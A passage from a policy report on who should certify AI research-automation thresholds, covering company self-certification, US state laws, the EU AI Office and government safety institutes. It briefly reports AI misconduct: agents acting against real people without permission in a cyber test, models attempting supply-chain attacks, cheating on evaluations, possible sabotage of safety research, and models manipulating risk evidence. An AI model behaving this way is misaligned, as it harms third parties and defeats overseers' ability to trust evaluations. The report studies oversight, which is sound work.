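The lower of the two levels from March 2025 no longer exists. Anthropic appears to have dropped it in the February rewrite, since later entries in the change log don't include its removal. That month, the company conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but the policy contains none for AI research.

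The July change is narrower. Suppose progress would have fallen to half the baseline pace without AI, and AI brings it back up to the baseline. AI has then doubled the pace, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count this as a crossing, because the trend might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The reasoning is sound, but the timing was awkward. The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the company assessed its models for the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list the new definition among the policy changes.

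Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons gives stronger grounds for suspicion. According to The Next Web, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build such weapons, but since May it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August Anthropic reported that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to declare that they had crossed the threshold.

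Mowshowitz predicted in August that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed, whatever the threshold's wording. Anthropic's November determination goes against the first prediction, since the company declared a crossing while still describing the catastrophic risk from its July models as low. But it had first narrowed the definition, and outsiders can't tell whether its models would have crossed sooner under an earlier wording.

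Rewriting a threshold is sometimes justified. Anthropic says the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty. The problem is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has crossed the threshold and also propose changes to it, although the board must approve any change and consult the Trust.

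### The incentive not to look

A company can avoid an unwelcome finding by not collecting the evidence. Anthropic's rule makes this easier because review becomes compulsory only after the company has concluded that a model crosses the threshold.

The August report showed a serious gap in what Anthropic knew about itself. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so no review system received the traffic. Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

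Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. It disclosed the failure, wrote that other unknown problems of the kind were now more likely, and changed its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". A company determined not to look would be unlikely to do this, so the episode is better evidence that developers overlook problems than that they hide them. Anthropic also admitted that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards, which supports the same conclusion.

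Anthropic's candour has limits, however. It had its model Claude Mythos 5 review a section of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model called the section largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected to the redaction of an important incident that Anthropic could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not change the report. METR reached a similar judgement about the company's public statement on acceleration.

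### The case for self-certification

Developers have information that nobody else can easily get. Mowshowitz reports the August results for "Model 2", which Anthropic kept internal. On Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can replace the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3 per cent. An outsider who tested only released models would have missed the second gap, which matters more for research automation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, so such gaps are likely to recur.

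Developers also know how their research works. OpenAI could build its debugging test because it had the bugs and records of how long its staff had taken to fix them. An outside examiner would need both, as well as help from the people who wrote the code.

The third advantage is speed. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable. It contained the problem within 90 minutes. No outside certifier could have responded as quickly. But the access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, so developers may still need other people to notice problems.

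These advantages also weaken as automation proceeds. Anthropic's policy warns that at the threshold, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Staff expertise is worth less if the staff depend on the systems they are assessing. Anthropic does not defend self-certification as permanent. Its policy states that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

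### What California and New York require

Two American states have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from using its models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

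Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

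New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators that brought it close to the Californian law. It requires similar frameworks, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version dropped the legislature's original ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let a court examine the developer's judgement.

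Neither law contains a threshold for research automation. California defines catastrophic risk by events such as an attack or a loss of control that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A doubling of a company's research speed is not by itself a reportable incident. A company's framework must explain how it sets and assesses thresholds, but the company chooses them and decides when it has crossed one.

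California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their frameworks, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the threshold is 2 and a company's own central estimate is just below 2, a statement that it has not yet crossed the threshold would probably be exempt. Anthropic says in the policy containing its research threshold that it handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the duty to follow a published framework may not cover every promise in that policy.

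Federal legislation could also override both state laws. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that leaked in 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

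## What do executives' claims about AI-written code prove?

Developers put their formal findings in safety reports and system cards. Their executives also use blog posts, earnings calls and press briefings to describe how AI affects the company's work. The numbers they give there are often larger than those in the formal documents, and nobody has to compare them with a threshold.

### The claims and the findings

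*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, makes the most detailed claims. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reported in it that as of May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. They also wrote that Anthropic's engineers "on average ship 8x as much code per quarter" as they did from 2021 to 2025.

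Further down, Favaro and Clark compare "the typical engineer" with 2024 alone and again get a multiple of eight. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so a baseline that includes 2025 should give a smaller multiple. Typical output also differs from average output, because a few very prolific people can pull up an average.

Anthropic's formal position was much more modest. In April, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling in the overall pace of progress, and that it was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In August, it still publicly reported "not yet by a factor of 2". Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the June post came a week after Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for its share offering, which led some observers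 to suspect hype. But Favaro and Clark warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Other companies' best-known figures are older. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Two years later, Google DeepMind still listed neither of its research levels as reached. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, estimated that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the code in its repositories. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its engineers were merging 70 per cent more code changes a week with its coding agent, Codex. Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models at the time, and OpenAI rated those below High for AI self-improvement.

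OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader claim at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ending a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

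OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has the same date, reports a debugging score below the company's indicator for High. High requires only that a model help each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fall short of High, but that would be odd. Brockman's opinion about a loosely defined term is weak evidence about any threshold.

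The formal finding changed eleven weeks later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High in its system card, while GPT-6.2 Sol, launched with it on 17 November, stayed below that level. OpenAI has therefore declared a crossing, as Anthropic has, although its High level doesn't require it to halt development.

### A share of code is not a speed

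A company where AI writes 80 per cent of the code may or may not be producing more code or saving its engineers time. If engineers still write as many lines by hand as before, total output has risen fivefold. If they write a fifth as many, total output hasn't changed, and they may have saved a great deal of time or spent it all instructing the AI and checking its work.

Anthropic's two figures are also awkward to reconcile. If output per engineer is eight times the old level and Claude writes exactly 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent is 1.6 times an engineer's entire former output. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code did not write that much themselves. Anthropic explains that its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes files that other software generates. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts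 and experimental code.

### From coding speed to research speed

Besides writing code, researchers choose experiments, wait for results and argue about what they mean. If coding takes a fraction *c* of their time and becomes *s* times faster, and nothing else changes, then by Amdahl's law their work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*).

If coding is half the job and becomes eight times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. If coding is 30 per cent of the job, the factor is about 1.4. Even if coding took no time, the factors would be only 2 and 1.4. Favaro and Clark also cite this formula, Amdahl's law, and report that human review of code has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

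The formula assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code, so researchers who finish 1.8 times as many projects also produce 1.8 times as much code. If coding was half their work, they can never produce more than twice as much. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much. Either they found worthwhile uses for much more code once it became easier to produce, or a lot of the extra code has little value.

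Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explored the first possibility in July. In his simplest model, research output is the amount of code raised to the power *c*, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − *c*. More code always raises output, but by less each time. If coding takes half of research time and other work stays the same, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If coding takes 30 per cent, the figure is about 1.9.

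Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and the estimated productivity gain barely changed. If code is a poor substitute, engineers shift their time away from coding, and they could only have produced eight times as much code if AI had made coding about 23 times faster. The productivity gain is then 2.75. If code is a good substitute, engineers spend most of their day coding, so a speed-up of about five is enough, and the gain is 2.91. Kwa notes that this stability is partly a mathematical coincidence that arises because the increase in code is close to eightfold.

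The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it would have been without AI, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. He settled on about 2.5 and said others at METR disagreed.

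One colleague thought that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times. In Kwa's simplest model, that makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive. A reader objected that Kwa assumes researchers use their time well and infers from this that the extra code must be useful. Someone who doubts that the code is so useful could infer from the same figures that researchers are using their time badly. The reader also suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which win customers but don't necessarily advance research.

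Kwa's figure may also be too low, because he assumed that AI helps only with code. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, his estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic has some evidence on whether AI helps with other work. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64 per cent of 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the models did better in only about 20 per cent of 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well.

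### From research speed to an acceleration factor

Faster researchers are still limited by the number of chips available for their experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which, if computing power stays the same, the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. The table applies this formula to several starting points. The last column uses the earlier example, in which algorithms and training compute each triple in a baseline year and AI speeds up only the progress in algorithms.

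| Starting point | Researchers' speed-up | Pace of research on algorithms | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is 30% of the work and 8 times faster | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Coding is 50% of the work and 8 times faster | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| All research work is 8 times faster | 8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

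On these assumptions, "eight times as much code" implies a doubling of progress only if everything else researchers do has also sped up eightfold. Kwa thought a researcher speed-up of about 3.5 times would be enough, because that doubles the pace of research. But Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, which also depend on training compute, so reaching it in this example takes a speed-up of about 7 times.

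The conversion is rough. METR's direct measurement in the autumn was about 1.9, well above what Kwa's estimate for the spring implies. AI may have become much more useful in between, other causes may have contributed, or the formula may give researchers too little weight. A certifier would do better to measure progress directly than to infer it from code.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The staff estimate in the table comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The February survey that METR criticised had only 16 respondents, but a larger sample doesn't help if people misjudge their own speed in the same direction. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

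METR's best-known evidence of such misjudgement, a randomised trial run between February and June 2025, is now dated. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer).

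METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable and thought the true gains were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Some ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task took.

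METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial no longer works. The slowdown measured in 2025 is therefore not evidence against a speed-up now. The gap between what developers felt and what METR timed is still a reason to distrust polls, especially since the newer trials can't be used to check them.

Epoch AI has tried another method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex, using three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing fraction of days. This method is better than counting lines, because padding adds little to the estimate. But it depends on the judgement of AI models, and a change that would have taken a person three days may not have been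 worth making.

### What a false claim can cost

A company takes the least legal risk when it makes a claim in a blog post or a remark to reporters. American rules against securities fraud can apply to both, but investors who sue generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery", which probably covers "Welcome to the AGI era". A specific figure such as 80 per cent is riskier, which may be one reason Anthropic explained in a footnote how it had counted.

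A false statement about catastrophic risk in a safety report exposes a company to penalties under California's SB 53, though these are small for a company of Anthropic's size. The law probably doesn't cover boasts about productivity.

A prospectus carries far more legal risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the offering price of their shares, and Anthropic was offering about $60 billion worth. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

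Companies have more latitude with opinions, and whether progress has doubled is largely a matter of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing is not a false statement just because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it omits facts about the basis for its opinion and so misleads a reasonable investor. Congress has also given companies some protection for forecasts, but not in a first public offering, so that protection does not cover the expectations on which Anthropic based its November determination.

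For these reasons, a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post of what a company believes about its own progress, but not much better evidence that the company is right. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews a prospectus for adequate disclosure but does not itself test how fast the company's models are improving.

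## Could a government safety institute be the certifier?

Several governments now employ technical staff to test AI models. Britain set up its institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since created similar bodies. The most likely candidates to certify a research automation threshold are the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Union's AI Office, which has a scientific panel of independent experts to advise it. None of them sells models, so none has a developer's commercial reasons to find or deny a crossing.

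| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the Commerce Secretary, no statute | Unit of a government department, no statutory powers | The EU's AI Act |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30 | Comes out of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | A small team, reduced by departures | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
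| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power over models on the EU market |

The American figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The British budget comes from the spending plans of DSIT, Britain's science department.

### The American and British institutes

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

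According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for research automation, but NIST lists no evaluation of it.

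Five large developers let CAISI test models before release. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and the Trump administration has since renegotiated both, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. Tests before release can miss models that a company uses only for its own research.

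AISI has more money than CAISI but no more power to compel anyone. Like CAISI, it tests models before release by agreement. In its review of 2025, AISI listed Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as companies that had committed to working with it. Microsoft agreed to collaborate with it in May 2026.

AISI has done more than CAISI to study research automation. Its published research topics include how well AI systems can conduct their own AI research. In 2024 it paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about the automation of AI research and how to test for it, and in April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. But most of the work it had published by 26 October 2026 concerned cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or model behaviour, and its list of publications includes no evaluation of whether a company had crossed a research automation threshold.

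AISI also had an accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed this, tightened its security, and in October published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on). A certifier of research automation would need access to models stronger than those on the market, so it would have to contain them at least as well as their developers do.

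### What CAISI did in three weeks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how quickly an institute can assess a model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the model on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. CAISI dated its 21-page report 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. To check its setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then ran nine tests covering cyberattack, software engineering, science and mathematics, and compared the results with those of American models. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI disagreed, mainly because of PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language.

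| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Models may have seen the answers to public tests in training, which would explain some of the difference, though the two tests also contain different kinds of task. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own test. It put GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyberattack ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

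It also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but never refused during ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit step by step. It answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

For the comparison, CAISI used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Its voluntary agreements therefore seem to give it more access than a paying user has, and it can catch a developer overstating a result.

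CAISI did not test research automation, but one of its methods would suit that purpose. It combines many tests into a single scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91 per cent with 400 more points. If CAISI scored every model a company had built, including unreleased models, it could see how many points the company gained per month and whether the rate had doubled. METR did much the same at Anthropic with a different index.

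Such an estimate would also have the same weaknesses as the tests. AISI has found that giving an agent more computing power in a test changes both its score and how fast the best models appear to be improving. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

CAISI would still lack the most important evidence. It didn't need permission to test GLM-5.2, but METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks and depended on the company's consent and confidential data. Tests alone also can't show whether AI caused a speed-up.

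Institutes can work faster than three weeks on a familiar subject. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, within eleven days of the Chinese model's release. New subjects take much longer. In February 2025, CAISI and the company Scale AI announced a partnership to build tests. Their first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry. It could choose AI research next, but a test that took another 20 months would probably arrive too late for the companies closest to their thresholds.

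### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet this condition. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

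Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer takes these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, forecasts when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached, and sends the framework to the AI Office.
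2. It sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release, with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.
3. It updates that report when it has grounds to think those reasons no longer hold.
4. It reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists automated AI research as a capability that can give rise to a risk, not as a separate risk. Signatories therefore have to consider it, but they still choose their own tiers and judge when a model has reached them.

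If the AI Office doubts what a developer has reported, it can require documents and further information. It may evaluate a model itself if that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

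If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

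### The qualified alert

The scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members, gives people outside the Commission a formal way to start an investigation. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category but the Commission has not put it there. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can include information it gathered on its own initiative, and can ask the Commission to obtain more from the developer.

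After an alert, the Commission may demand information and evaluate the model once it has informed the AI Board, but it doesn't have to. The panel is not a certifier, because its alert is a reasoned suspicion and the Commission decides what follows. Still, neither the American nor the British institute has a comparable legal route for independent experts to trigger an inspection.

The alert has two weaknesses as a tool for research automation. It has to be about a model, but Anthropic's November determination was not about any existing model. The Act also largely exempts models that a developer uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, and those are the models most likely to be doing AI research.

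The panel might have an answer to both. The Act requires developers to address systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. If a model on sale in Europe also did much of its developer's research, the panel could argue that this use created a risk the developer had to assess. The developer would probably answer that faster research is not yet a concrete risk. The panel would have a stronger case if it could show that particular safeguards were falling behind.

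The AI Office also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six parts. One part covered loss of control, but none was devoted to research automation.

### What the Institute for Progress wants CAISI to do

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made 23 recommendations about automated AI research in August 2026. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to control its pace. IFP found good evidence that AI was taking over more research tasks, but thought it much less clear how much this would speed up progress or what harm it would do. It therefore looked for measures that would be useful even if the fears proved wrong.

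IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and has previously recommended a staff of 184. It considers autonomy more important than size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place staff inside AI companies, organise outside evaluators and pay companies to do priority safety work.

CAISI would also write guidelines on automated research, after consulting companies and evaluators such as METR. These would include thresholds for unacceptable risk, the amount of human oversight required, and commitments that take effect when a model reaches a given level. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving researchers and computing power from the riskiest research into safety work, defences and wider use of existing AI. IFP doesn't think current automation justifies this move,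 and sees the main value in planning for it before it is needed.

Other agencies would have supporting roles. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, with CAISI supplying evaluations to the agencies that deal with disease, cyberattack and financial risk. The National Security Agency would give CAISI data on how much AI raises productivity in the NSA's own code-breaking and related work, which would be rare evidence from outside the developers. Intelligence agencies would track AI research in China and warn of imminent dangers. National institutes in different countries would work together on guidelines and on ways to verify compliance with an agreement.

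These proposals would make CAISI much better informed, but writing a threshold is different from ruling on whether a company has crossed it. IFP also opposes legally requiring companies to publish data on automation itself, and would require them to disclose publicly only how they manage the risks. A certifier that relied on the automation data would still need companies to volunteer it.

Two bills that IFP describes go further in one respect, by requiring confidential reports to the government. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that, "when unprompted", had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This is close to a legal threshold, but the developer would still be the first to judge whether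 its model had met it.

### The case for and against

An institute's main advantage is public authority. Legislators can attach duties to a government body's finding more easily than to a nonprofit's, and people who dislike the finding can hold a government responsible for it. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one" to analyse test results and make policy decisions. His company builds tests for governments and could have claimed a larger role for itself. IFP also distinguishes advising from deciding, arguing that only elected leaders have the legitimacy to redirect the industry's resources.

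A government institute can also handle secrets. Adam Beaumont, who led AISI in 2025, came from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and an institute can draw on classified reports about foreign developers. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but that may be changing. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials wanted to move testing into a classified framework run by national-security agencies. Such a certifier could see more evidence, but the public would have to take its findings on trust.

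The most serious objection is that the American and British institutes depend on companies' goodwill. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and publish the results. A regulator can buy a car without the manufacturer's consent, but it can't buy a company's unreleased models or its records of computing power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider AISI highly effective, write that its access to models before release is under threat. IFP proposes placing government staff inside companies but includes no penalty for companies that refuse them. The EU can impose penalties, but the exemption for internal research limits its access.

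Institutes also pay less than AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri reply that AISI has nevertheless brought leading technical people into government. That is good evidence for Britain but little evidence for CAISI, because Britain gives its institute a startup-like structure and more than six times CAISI's budget. A shortage of experts would affect independent evaluators too. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

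A new government can redirect an institute, and so can an existing one whose priorities change. In February 2025, Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name and dropped bias from its remit. At CAISI, the American institute, the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported. Two former officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn the White House asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

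Critics of that arrangement fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Its defenders say that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. IFP also wants a direct line to the White House, but as a channel for CAISI's advice. A certifier would be safer if the president could not dismiss its director at will and if it had a duty to publish its findings. The House committee's bill would at least make CAISI harder to abolish.

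Finally, a government may want its own developers to win. CAISI's official tasks include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. An American finding that an American company had crossed a threshold could invite the foreign regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, but it still publishes assessments of Chinese models, according to NIST's list. Britain has a similar interest. In October, HM Treasury promised to help British AI companies grow (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

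AISI depends on OpenAI's cooperation, but in September 2026 it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This shows that AISI will criticise a company it relies on, but because OpenAI is American, it does not show that AISI would rule against a British company. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests a safeguard, since two institutes with different national interests are harder to influence than one. However, the two institutes share an interest when the model is Chinese, and a model from either of their own countries would be a harder test.

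## Could independent experts be the certifier, and are there enough of them?

A developer that certifies itself has a conflict of interest, and a government institute answers to a government that may want its own developers to win. Independent experts could in principle avoid both problems. They could work at a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, at a government-licensed private auditor, or on a panel appointed by a government or the parties to a contract.

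| | Nonprofit evaluator | Licensed private auditor | Appointed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer, by inviting it | The developer, from a list of licence holders, or an agency that assigns one | A government, or the parties to a contract |
| Who pays it | Donors | The developer, through fees or a common fund | Whoever appoints it |
| What it may see | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Whatever the licensing law lists | Whatever its statute or contract allows |
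| Whom its finding binds | Nobody | The developer, if the law attaches penalties | Those who agreed, or whom the law obliges, to accept it |

So far only nonprofit evaluators have reviewed a research automation threshold from outside. Licensed auditors exist only in proposals, and the EU's scientific panel can raise an alert but can't make binding decisions.

### METR's money and ties

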